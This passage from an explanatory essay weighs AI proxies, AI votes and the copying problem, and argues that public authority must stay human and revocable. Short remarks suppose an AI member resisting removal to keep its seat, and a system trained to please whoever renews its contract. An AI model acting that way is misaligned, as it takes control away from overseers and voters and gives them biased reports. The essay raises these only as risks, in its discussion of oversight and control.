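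Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving the underlying model's default answer instead of the user's view. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interview figure rests on 33 opinions and similar wording doesn't prove that an agent got its user wrong. The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale from pure principle to drafted policy.

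Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys (2026) attribute this partly to low stakes, since people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome changes nothing. They designed the correction feature as an afterthought and now think it deserves the most attention. A correction also affects only what the agent writes in future, so users have to find and fix each earlier opinion by hand, which takes more work when the agent has been more active.

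Low and Duys accept that learning what someone would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for them. Hidalgo asks whether the preferences people give their twins should expire. An expiry date would at least make citizens renew their authorization from time to time.

### Team Mirai

Japan's Team Mirai party uses AI to gather and draft proposals, but people hold its seats in parliament. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), Takahiro Anno, an engineer, started the party in 2025. It won one upper-house seat that July, and in February 2026 it won eleven lower-house seats with almost 7% of the vote. A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If enough other citizens back the idea,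 it becomes an official proposal, and the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament.

Asking users for confirmation before acting makes a large difference. Someone who ignores Team Mirai's chatbot doesn't contribute, but Habermolt's agents can act without the user and leave them to object later, so a user who pays no attention may have an opinion on record that they don't hold.

| Proposal or system | How it learns a person's views | When the person steps in | What the result does |
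|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic swarm | Training, by a method not yet specified | Whenever the owner chooses | Decides legislation |
| Augmented democracy | Surveys, corrections and optional personal data | To correct the twin or change its algorithm | Predicts votes, with no legal force |
| Political proxy | Past votes and conversations | When the proxy is unsure, or on issues the owner cares about most | Ranges from advice to binding votes |
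| Habermolt | Interviews | After the agent has acted, if the user chooses | Produces a consensus statement |
| Team Mirai | A conversation about one problem | Before the party receives the summary | Gives elected lawmakers a proposal |

Many of Team Mirai's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men. The party takes no position on divisive issues, but puts them to a direct vote and doesn't act without consensus. Its success is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work in a dispute over taxes. People who build such tools have similar doubts. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. They agreed most widely that real political incentives will defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation.

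### How one model could change a result

In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), the philosopher Ted Lechterman makes the main objection to Hidalgo's proposal, which is that the experts who design the algorithms would become "de facto kingmakers". Probably only a vote could legitimately authorise that power, so people might just replace one kind of representative with another.

A small bias in a model could be enough to change the result of a close vote, even if nobody at the company that built it intended the bias. Suppose that 60,000 voters use proxies built on one model, and that it wrongly switches 2% of their votes to the same side. Each of those 1,200 votes is a loss for one side and a gain for the other, so the margin shifts by 2,400. A measure that should have failed by 30,900 to 29,100 would pass by 30,300 to 29,700. If the same 1,200 errors fell in either direction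 at random, they would mostly cancel out, and the margin would typically shift by only about 70. Voters would struggle to notice the bias, since a proxy that errs 2% of the time looks very reliable to its owner.

Competition in Hidalgo's marketplace offers one defence. If three models shared the voters equally and only one was biased, 400 votes would switch and the margin would shift by 800. But competition helps only if the models err in different ways. Some Habermolt users run their own agents, presumably on a wider range of models, and those agents' opinions were just as alike, at 0.747. Low and colleagues take this to suggest that language models in general converge on such topics. If they also converged on how to vote, three suppliers would help very little.

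Audits look more promising. Hidalgo suggests publishing estimates of each algorithm's accuracy and bias. An election authority could, for example, ask a random sample of 1,000 voters to decide a question for themselves and then compare their answers with their proxies' votes. With the bias in the example, the audit would find about 20 votes wrongly moved to one side and hardly any to the other. But the auditors would have to see how people in the sample voted, which weakens the secret ballot. They also could not easily tell whether a proxy had made a mistake or the voter had changed their mind after reading the bill. The same difficulty arises in interpreting corrections made by Habermolt's users.

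The last defence is that citizens can overrule their proxies. If the 1,200 voters in the example did so at the rate Habermolt's users revised opinions, they would correct about 105 votes, and the margin would still shift by almost 2,200. The comparison is rough because some of Habermolt's users may have had nothing to correct, and a binding vote would attract more attention than an online discussion. But overruling a proxy takes the time and attention that the proxy is supposed to save. Most people in Madrid did not take part even though real money was at stake. A safer rule would have the proxy abstain unless its owner confirmed the vote, but turnout might then fall back towards Madrid's.

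Even a perfectly accurate proxy would have a drawback. AI Frontiers argues that people form political preferences through education and debate, rather than already having them for a machine to find. Citizens who left the debating to their proxies might lose the habit, or start to believe the proxy's version of their views. Hidalgo hopes instead that the twins' votes would give people something to debate. Both could happen, and the result probably depends on whether people see the twins' votes before or after the decision.

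The AI Frontiers essay also proposes letting AI proxies represent those who cannot vote, such as children, animals and future generations. It does not propose giving AI systems votes of their own.

### Could an AI system deserve a vote?

Philosophers make a more careful case for giving AI a political voice than Adam Holt did in his New Zealand petition. They argue that an AI system would have a claim to political representation if it had the capacities that give people that claim and if laws bound it as they bind people.

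*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI system called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic rules govern her life, but she cannot vote, own property or sign contracts, and her developer keeps her from forming political views because it fears annoying customers. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with such capacities have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them.

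*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) supports the argument with a principle of non-discrimination. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon. Anyone who would deny Emma a vote then has to find some other relevant difference.

Emma may not be entitled to vote even if she has moral status, because moral status alone does not bring a vote. Children and foreign visitors have full moral status, and neither can vote. Emma would also have to be capable of political judgement and be a lasting member of the community. If she fell short on either, she might still deserve representation, but a human guardian could provide it.

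It is also very hard to know whether a real system resembles Emma. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nobody knows the criteria for consciousness, and that asking the system won't help much. Companies have commercial reasons both to build systems that act as if they have feelings and to train systems to deny having them.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) try to avoid the question of consciousness. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that someone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, so a non-sentient AI system with both powers would be a person with a claim to full political rights. They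 think that no current system qualifies and that the powers will not appear by themselves, so developers would most likely have to build them in deliberately.

Many people will object that a being without feelings loses nothing by not having a vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that a liberal state does not check what its citizens experience before considering their claims, and should not impose a disputed theory of consciousness on everyone. This reply is more convincing when applied to beings who already live among us as citizens than to the decision whether to build them.

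### The copying problem

If Emma deserved a vote, her copies apparently would too. If she lived in a city of 60,000 human voters and doubled in number every day, she and her copies would outnumber the humans after sixteen days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom add that an enormous digital majority would be entitled to control welfare payments and the system of property rights.

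The copies could also serve someone else's cause. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society would have to either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. This is a worse form of the kingmaker objection, because a developer could create as many digital citizens as it could afford to run, instead of only switching some existing votes through a biased proxy.

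Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see a deeper difficulty, which is that one person, one vote assumes people are easy to count. An artificial person might split into a thousand duplicates before the polls opened and merge back into one after they closed, and it is hard to see how many votes it should have.

### Remedies for copying

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging a remedy by whether people would accept it for themselves if they had the same abilities as digital minds. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies with such machines would probably restrict their use, so it may be fair to restrict digital minds similarly.

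Under their simplest remedy, anyone who makes copies has to share one vote with them. If Emma made 999 copies, she and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so she would gain no voting power by copying herself. The rule also handles splitting and merging, because the total is always one vote. It becomes unfair as the copies become more different from each other. After ten years in different jobs they might disagree about everything, but each would still have only a thousandth of a human's vote. A developer could also evade the rule by training many new minds that were not copies of anyone.

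Limits on creating minds would close that gap. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or a bond that covers a new mind's needs before anyone may create it. Bostrom and Shulman say that enforcement would require society to govern what happens on any hardware that could house such minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. In *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion about emulated human minds, one commenter objects to licensing. The commenter argues that unlicensed copies may become a huge disenfranchised majority if they have no rights, but that the government will have to suppress illegal copying brutally if they gain full rights as soon as they exist.

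Bostrom and Shulman lean towards the first of these when they suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. This would remove the incentive to make them, but it would punish the copies for their creator's offence. Bostrom and Shulman defend the unequal treatment on practical grounds and accept that the copies could have the same moral status as other minds.

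Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds to support lasting protections for humans, so that even a digital majority would vote to keep those protections. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer consent in this way, and compare it to shaping the preferences of human children. It would give the designers great power, because their choices would determine how most of the electorate voted on the protections.

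Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that small adjustments to existing rules will be enough. They would accept artificial persons as persons but rethink what humans and artificial persons owe each other, because human political rights were made for beings who die, cannot be in two places at once and have roughly equal abilities. On that view, an artificial person would have valid claims on the state, but these might not include an equal vote.

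## The case that authority must stay human and revocable

The main case against giving AI systems a seat is that authority comes from people granting power over themselves, and they need to be able to take it back. This case does not depend on the copying problem or on whether machines have minds.

This position has a moderate and a strict version. In the moderate version, a machine may exercise public power if people give it a clearly limited mandate, supervise it and can withdraw the mandate. In the strict version, some decisions must stay with people however good the controls are. A supporter of the moderate version could give a city's software a one-year mandate to refuse incomplete permit applications under a named official. A supporter of the strict version might accept that and still insist that only human councillors vote on zoning rules.

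### A machine under a mandate

*Who May Command?*, an August 2026 Boston Global Forum essay by Nguyen, sets out the moderate version of this case. The essay, which has no legal force, rules out any machine authority that the human principal cannot understand, observe and revoke in time, but it leaves room for authority that meets all three conditions.

Nguyen sets two conditions. The first is that every machine's mandate must be knowingly granted, closely watched and revocable. He thinks the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who approves what the system does, is necessary but not enough to meet this condition. The person may not understand the plan, may be too slow to intervene, or may get a choice only after the important action has begun. There may also be too many requests to examine. If software sends a permit official 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds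 for each. Her signature would satisfy a law that requires human approval, but she would have little control over the decisions.

Nguyen also expects the person in command to be able to step in before an irreversible action. A system is not under command if it can widen its own permissions or keep running after someone revokes them, no matter how many approval screens it has. A city that took this seriously would have to limit how many recommendations each official received, or properly audit a sample and stop claiming that the official had reviewed them all.

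The second condition is that the people in charge must hold a mandate from those they govern, use it openly, and be subject to review, challenge and removal. Nguyen warns of a danger that "the machine obeys too well", and imagines a dictatorship in which the ruler sets the goal, the ministries supervise the model and the police control the data. The system identifies dissenters, censors speech and restricts travel as its designers intended, and it stays under human control throughout.

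This warning is probably the most valuable part of the essay. Rulers have always needed clerks and police officers to carry out their orders, and some of them refused, leaked or stalled. Obedient software would remove that check. The United Arab Emirates' AI cabinet adviser would fail Nguyen's second condition even if its engineers controlled it perfectly, because the cabinet does not answer to voters.

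Nguyen asks for an unbroken chain from the consent of the public, through institutions limited by law, to a particular human principal and only then to the machine. He does not ask whether the person in command acts lawfully, because sophisticated autocracies also have constitutions and courts and observe them. For an Ontario building permit, the chain would run from voters to the provincial legislature, to the chief building official and then to the software. If the chain breaks above the official, people are using the machine to dominate others, and if it breaks below her, the machine is acting on its own.

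### Who controls the controls

Nguyen admits that the two conditions are in tension. To keep machines under command, somebody has to log what they do, monitor them continuously, link every important action to an identity and be able to stop a system wherever it runs. A government that wanted to track its critics would need much the same tools. For example, the logs of a system that decides welfare claims would also record who had claimed what, and why.

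He answers that no single company, ministry or alliance should hold all this machinery. Independent bodies must be able to verify it, people must be able to challenge it in law, and the public must authorise it through institutions accountable to those they govern. This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with his demand that people be able to revoke a machine's power immediately.

Suppose a ministry, a court and an independent auditor share the power to stop an AI system that administers welfare payments. If all three have to agree, a faulty system may go on cutting off payments while they argue. If any one of them can act alone, a minister could stop a properly working system just because its decisions embarrassed the government. One compromise would let any of the three halt the system for a few days but require a second body's agreement to extend the halt. Nguyen does not go into this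 detail, but a legislature would have to.

The Forum has set up the AIWS Trust Observatory to do some of the monitoring, and published its founding framework on 27 September 2026. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, nobody under observation may fund the Observatory, everyone it examines has a right of reply, and it may not base a public conclusion solely on confidential sources. It can issue warnings and name who ought to act, but it cannot stop a system or order anyone else to do so. It may therefore help with verification, but it leaves open who should have the power to shut a system down. Nguyen also founded the wider AIWS initiative, so he is partly arguing for an institution of his own.

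### A named answerer and irreversible acts

In two later papers in its series, *No Power Without a Mandate* and *No AI Agent Without Identity*, the Forum demands a mandate and a human who answers for every consequential action. The Michael Dukakis Institute states the principle this way: "Work can be delegated. Answerability cannot."

The Forum wants the human who will answer for the system to be named before anyone deploys it. After a scandal, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. The developer can say that the ministry chose the settings, and the ministry can say that it relied on the developer. Naming someone in advance makes this harder, provided that the person knew about the role and agreed to it.

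The Forum also wants a human to authorise every irreversible step. The Institute illustrates this with an experiment reported in October 2026 by Gabriel Ocana-Santero, who runs Exin Therapeutics. He gave an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 5, nineteen candidate gene therapies, a mouse model of epilepsy and a motorised surgical rig. The agent chose the therapy and the brain region and worked out where to inject. A vet approved each irreversible step, and a physical emergency stop could cut power to every motor. When the agent calculated that its target lay outside the rig's range, it declined to continue, despite pressure to do so. It was right, because an earlier manual adjustment had thrown the system off.

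The rule about irreversible steps carries over to government fairly well. A city that wrongly refuses a permit can reverse the decision the following week, but it cannot give a family back a house it wrongly demolished. So even under the moderate version, people still make some decisions, those where nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

The Forum also concludes from the experiment that a safe system must be able to refuse. This is harder to apply to public office. An agent that declines to operate leaves the mouse as it was, but an AI official that refused to process hostel permits would in effect ban hostels. A public body would need a rule that sent every refusal straight to a person with the power to decide.

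### Decisions that legislators want to reserve

Some legislators support the strict version, though so far mostly in non-binding texts. On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Members accepted that AI can help with evidence for policy and with simplifying and evaluating EU law. But they held that it must never replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, as EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports.

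The resolution is not binding, as the Turkish news site Haberler noted in *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026). It came from the Parliament's own-initiative procedure, which lets members state a position without making law. Kefalogiannis (2026), who drafted it, argued in *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* that governing AI is a constitutional matter as well as a technical one, because AI affects how institutions exercise public power. His March draft asked for AI tools to find national laws that need amending. It lacked the line about political responsibility, which members presumably added later.

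The resolution's wording on purely automated decisions might still allow a seat like SKAI's at the Kazakh state fund, because a board of seven people and one AI member does not make such decisions. Whether the seat replaced human political responsibility would depend on who was accountable for the system's vote.

The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had taken a similar position a week earlier. She told members that AI could help them draft amendments but that they must remain personally responsible for all legislative decisions, as Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. The Parliament is also preparing rules on how its members use AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. Those rules may affect members' daily work more than the resolution does.

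The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, adopted the resolution *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) on 24 June 2026. The resolution makes recommendations to governments but cannot bind them. The committee's draft, in a report of the same title by Bergamini (2026), called for democratic oversight of AI systems from development to deployment, so that they "empower humans without replacing them".

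This is less strict than it sounds, because the draft does not identify any decision that only people may make. It recommends that governments consider red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on "super" AI, but those limits would restrict what developers may build and leave open which offices a machine may hold. It also encourages large AI-powered public consultations. Bergamini's explanatory memorandum describes "algocracy", in which a conscious superintelligence rules in place of elected representatives, as only a hypothesis for now. But a government could hand over a good deal of power to software without consciousness or superintelligence.

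The draft urges states to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that would bind its members once in force. It also warns against governments using AI for mass surveillance, predictive policing and censorship. Nguyen therefore somewhat overstates his case when he writes that nearly all of the world's effort goes into controlling machines rather than limiting the people who command them.

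None of this would have stopped Albania from naming a virtual minister, a step that came before the country's Constitutional Court.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each house and then from voters. It would invalidate any law made that way, but lawmakers could still use AI for research and to compile, compare and summarise laws.

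It would be very hard to tell whether AI had helped legislators or replaced them. In 2024 an Arizona representative, Alexander Kolodin, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. If a vote by human legislators is enough to make a law a human decision, even a bill written entirely by AI would qualify. If members must also have thought the text through for themselves, many existing laws might fail the test, since legislators often adopt bills from staff and lobbyists with few changes. Anyone who disliked a law could then go to court and allege that a chatbot had made the real choices. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would determine whether it had. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban has to be precise about what people may not use and who may not use it.

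Another California bill concerns political participation rather than decision-making. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that State Senator Christopher Cabaldon wants to prevent AI systems from counting as members of the public under the state's transparency and participation laws. An AI system would then lack a resident's standing to speak at a council meeting. Cabaldon says that AI-generated requests and comments are already overwhelming small local governments. Because this is an ordinary bill, it would not need voters' approval, unlike Krell's amendment.

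### Who would answer for the decision

Metsola's demand for personal responsibility points to the argument from answerability. Someone who loses her home because of a public decision is entitled to an explanation, and to see the person responsible suffer some consequence if the reasons were bad. Only a moral agent, a being that can act on reasons and deserve blame, can give her both. An AI system can produce an explanation, but nobody can punish it, so on this argument it should not make the decision.

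The argument applies to today's systems but may not apply to every possible one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's artificial persons, which have a sense of justice and aims of their own, might be capable of deserving blame.

The best reply is that someone else can answer for what an AI does. Ministers answer for the work of officials they have never met, and employers pay for their employees' mistakes. A law could require every AI member of a public body to have a human sponsor, who would explain its votes and lose their post if it did serious harm. The Forum's named answerer is much the same idea, so supporters of the moderate version have already accepted this reply. The argument supports the strict version only if a sponsor cannot answer for the AI.

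If the sponsor can overrule each of an AI system's votes before it counts, the sponsor is making the decision and the AI system is an adviser, whatever its title. If the sponsor cannot overrule the votes, they are unfairly blamed for something outside their control, and a public body that relied on this arrangement would soon find that only reckless or desperate people applied for the sponsor's post.

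A better arrangement would make sponsors answer for what they can control, such as choosing the system, checking its record and suspending it when mistakes build up. This could work well for building permits, where a sponsor could see how many decisions reviewers had overturned. It would work badly for a parliamentary vote on assisted dying, which has no error rate to check. Voters also want to know the reasons for their representative's vote, and the sponsor could only pass on the system's explanation or guess at a better one.

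Voters can hold a person responsible when AI only advises. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that the public reaction was "We elected a president, not an algorithm". People disliked Lee's source, but they knew whom to blame. If Gemini had had a vote in the cabinet, they would have had to work out whether to blame Google, the minister who installed it or the person who wrote its instructions.

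An institution can also answer for a machine's decision by reversing it and paying compensation. For someone who has wrongly lost a benefit, this may matter more than seeing anyone punished. But people inside institutions can shift the blame among themselves for years. Ministers and senior officials were in charge of Australia's Robodebt scheme the whole time it was using automated calculations to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients. Putting a person in charge helps only if that person expects to face hard questions and can act on what they reveal.

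### Living under the rules one makes

Krell told NPR that human experience is essential to good lawmaking. Her remark touches on a wider argument from reciprocity, that people who make rules should have to live under them. A councillor who votes to cut a bus route may have to wait longer for a bus herself, or at least hear from neighbours who do. She therefore knows something about the effects of her vote and has a reason to be careful. Residents may also accept a burden more readily when she shares it. An AI member would not have to live with the effects of its votes in this way.

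But many people hold lawful authority without living under the rules they apply. The final court of appeal for the Bahamas is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which sits in London and whose judges do not have to live in the Bahamas. One of the independent directors of Kazakhstan's state fund runs an energy company in Abu Dhabi. Even elected legislators vote on conscription when they are too old to serve and on benefits they will never need to claim.

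These examples show that not every office requires reciprocity, but they give less support to letting a machine make laws. The judges in London interpret laws that the Bahamian parliament can change, and the Kazakh government can dismiss a foreign director. Outsiders who make the rules meet much more resistance. In 1997 foreign governments gave the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina, an international official, the power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians, and critics have compared the office to colonial rule. The elderly legislator who votes for conscription is also a weak parallel, because she escapes one law but lives under nearly all the others, while an AI member would live under none.

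The argument's point about knowledge is easier to answer. An AI system could read every complaint that passengers had sent to the bus company in ten years, far more than a councillor hears from her neighbours. Coglianese also points out that people have biases and limitations, and that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. But the system will not share the consequences of a bad decision. Reciprocity is therefore a fairly good reason to keep legislatures human, but a weak reason to keep an AI system off a panel that checks drawings against a building code.

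### Removing a ruler

Nguyen makes the argument from removal, which is that a mandate is real only if the people who gave it can see how the holder uses it and can take it back. Voters may choose badly, but they can correct the choice at the next election. If they could not remove an official, she would no longer depend on them for her power, however well she governed.

One strong reply from supporters of AI seats is that a machine could be easier to remove than a person. To recall a member of the California legislature, voters need signatures equal to 20% of the last vote for the seat, and then they have to win an election. An AI member would have no pension to protect and no right to serve out a term. A statute could impose terms that few human politicians would accept, ending the AI's seat every year unless the legislature voted to renew it and letting a small number of citizens force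 an earlier vote.

It matters who can remove an AI member. Kazakhstan's citizens, unlike its government, have no direct way to dismiss SKAI. A seat that only the government can cancel mainly adds to the government's power. It also weakens one of the best arguments for having an AI member, that it would oppose a corrupt majority. Many democracies make judges hard to dismiss so that they can rule against the government without fear. If a minister could switch off the AI member after an awkward vote, it would be no more independent than the minister's own staff. Giving the power of removal to voters or a large majority of the legislature would protect it better, but would also make removal harder, and the reply was attractive because removal was easy.

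Elections also influence politicians while they are still in office. A mayor who wants another term has a reason to fix the roads. An AI system that does not care about keeping its seat lacks that reason. One that did care would be more worrying, because it would have a motive to resist removal. That pressure would have to fall on the developer or sponsor instead. A developer who feared losing the contract might improve the system, or might train it to please whoever decides on renewal.

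Removing an AI from its seat may also leave most of its power in place, since the same model could still be drafting papers for every human member. Calo warns that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn how to write laws. A legislature in that position could vote out its AI member and still need its help to write bills.

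## Whether being right more often gives a right to decide

If an AI system made better decisions than a city council, some residents would lose permits, money or even their homes because the council stayed in charge. Supporters of AI seats can fairly ask what justifies those losses. One of the most influential modern theories of authority appears to support their position.

### Authority as a service

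The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is justified only if it serves the people under it. Under his normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over a person if she is "likely better to comply" with the reasons that already apply to her by treating that party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Can Raz’s Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes this wording from Raz's 1986 statement of the thesis.

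For example, a hiker has reason to avoid avalanches whether or not anyone tells her to. If she would avoid more of them by obeying the warden's trail closures than by judging the snow herself, the warden passes the test for trail closures.

Raz's second idea, the pre-emption thesis, is that a directive replaces the reasons behind it. Once the warden has closed the trail, the hiker should not weigh the closure against the blue sky and the firm-looking snow. The warden has already considered the snow, so the hiker would be counting it twice.

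In a later article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz modified parts of the account and defended the rest. He also set a second condition alongside the thesis, that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself. A computer program might choose better spouses than most people do, but it would have no authority over whom they marry.

### Twenty bad decisions against twelve

Suppose a council must approve or refuse in each of 100 cases, and 20 of its decisions are bad. An AI system that considers the same cases makes 12 bad decisions.

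Raz's thesis compares obeying with judging for oneself, so applying it to a resident requires her own error count as well as these two figures. If she would go wrong 30 times on her own, both the council and the system pass the test, but both fail it if she would go wrong only 10 times.

The thesis can also apply to the council, which has reasons to decide well. The council would cut its bad decisions from 20 to 12 if it treated the system's verdicts as binding, so the system would seem to have authority over it.

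Whether being right more often gives the system a right to decide depends on how well the council can spot the system's mistakes. Suppose both are wrong in the same 5 cases and disagree in 22 others, where the system is right in 15 and the council in 7.

| What the council does | Bad decisions in 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 20 |
| Overrules it in half of their disagreements, picked at random | 16 on average |
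| Always follows it | 12 |
| Overrules it in 6 cases and is right in 5 of them | 8 |
| Overrules it only in the 7 cases where the council is right | 5 |

The second row shows why Raz wanted directives to replace a person's own weighing of reasons. A council that followed the system arbitrarily, only some of the time, would lose half of the benefit. But the fourth row shows that a council fairly good at spotting the system's mistakes would do better by keeping the final say. Raz left open whether a directive binds people when it is clearly wrong. If it does not, the council could treat the system as an authority most of the time and still overrule its clear mistakes.

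So the thesis supports giving the system binding power only if the council cannot tell when to overrule it. Whether the council can tell depends on its own abilities as well as on the system, and a city could test this before giving the system any power.

### What the figures leave out

Somebody had to decide which decisions were bad. This is fairly easy for a staircase, which an engineer can measure, but closing a library is partly a question of values. In the example, the system does better than the council in 15 cases and worse in 7. A different panel of judges could change which one comes out ahead. If it reversed the verdict on 5 of those 15 cases, the council would have 15 bad decisions and the system 17.

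The philosopher Fabienne Peter makes a more general version of this point in *Political Authority and Expertise*, arguing that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. This casts doubt on whether the 12 and the 20 mean anything, and it applies much more to a council's budget than to its building permits.

The totals also don't show who suffers from the mistakes. The council's 20 bad decisions might fall evenly on four wards, five in each, while 9 of the system's 12 fall on one ward and one falls on each of the other three. The city as a whole would gain, but one ward would go from five bad decisions to nine. Raz's thesis applies person by person, so the system might have authority over residents of three wards and none over those in the fourth. Residents of the fourth ward also have moral reasons to care about the rest of the city,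 which might change the answer. An adviser can easily have authority over some people and not others, but a law has to bind everyone in the city.

In *Authority and Expertise*, the political philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues that experts' directives are useful only if people can identify what the expert requires more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. In a society whose members hold very different views, he argues, citizens normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. Competing AI systems could easily give people reason to obey different experts. If a resident had good grounds to rely on one company's model and a neighbour had good grounds to rely on another's, they would have no common authority when the models disagreed about their shared fence.

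Raz's second condition also excludes decisions that are more important to make for oneself than to make well. A town might reasonably care more about choosing its own memorial than about choosing the best one. But Raz framed the condition in terms of a person deciding for herself, and it is less clear whether it covers a town that decides by majority vote, since the outvoted residents do not decide for themselves either. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If good directives are all that matter, electing the council matters only to the extent that elections improve its decisions.

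The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that Raz's thesis gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. Someone who would retire richer by obeying a financial adviser has an excellent reason to do what the adviser says, but she does not wrong the adviser by ignoring the advice. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall agrees with Raz that the orders of a real authority replace other reasons, but he explains this through accountability, meaning that a person under an authority has to answer to someone for disobeying. It is hard to see how a builder who disobeyed a permit program could be answerable to the program, although he might be answerable to the city.

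### Correct, but not the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which they are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule.

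Critics of democracy have long compared politics to medicine, where nobody would vote on how to treat a dying patient. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Expertise is a poor basis because people may not accept that a given person is an expert.

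He imagines that one religion is true and that its followers know what it implies for politics. If knowledge gave authority, they would have the right to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt the religion. A believer may find this attractive until she considers that the true religion might be someone else's.

Estlund lets an objection block a justification only if it comes from what he calls a qualified point of view, though the objection may be mistaken. Someone who rejects a law because he thinks his race should rule has no moral claim to an argument he would accept. In an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applied this test to giving economists extra votes. He wrote that it was enough to block the justification that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists knew best.

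The same goes for the AI system that made 12 bad decisions. A resident might suspect that the test cases were unrepresentative, or think that the judges undervalued libraries. If her doubts are reasonable, the system's accuracy does not give it authority, even if she is wrong.

A good reply from Caplan is that majorities boss people around too. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks why it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better but acceptable to rule them without knowing better. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's appeal to what people could generally accept is close to a circular defence of democracy.

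Estlund agrees that majorities boss people, but he argues that democratic laws bind them because the procedure tends to make good decisions and because all qualified points of view can accept that it does. He does not think the majority's greater numbers justify its rule, or that fairness alone does. If fairness were enough, a town could replace its elections with coin flips, which would give everyone equal influence, since nobody would have any. People would rightly refuse, because they expect voters to do at least somewhat better than a coin. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner whom he privately thinks innocent, and neighbours may not punish a man whom the jury has acquitted, even if the jury was wrong. But people would have little reason to respect verdicts reached at random.

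Estlund's standard allows more scope for AI authority than the slogan suggests. It favors the most accurate procedure among those that are generally acceptable, so an AI system that was both acceptable and more accurate would have a case for authority. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

He also argues that an arrangement can have authority over people who never agreed to it, if refusing to agree would have been wrong. For example, a resident might have no reasonable ground for rejecting the authority of a system that decides when to open a river's flood gates, because everyone can read the water level afterwards and almost everyone wants houses to stay dry. But if a system decided where to put a new road, there would be plenty of reasonable doubt about what it was trying to achieve.

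### An equal say that everyone can see

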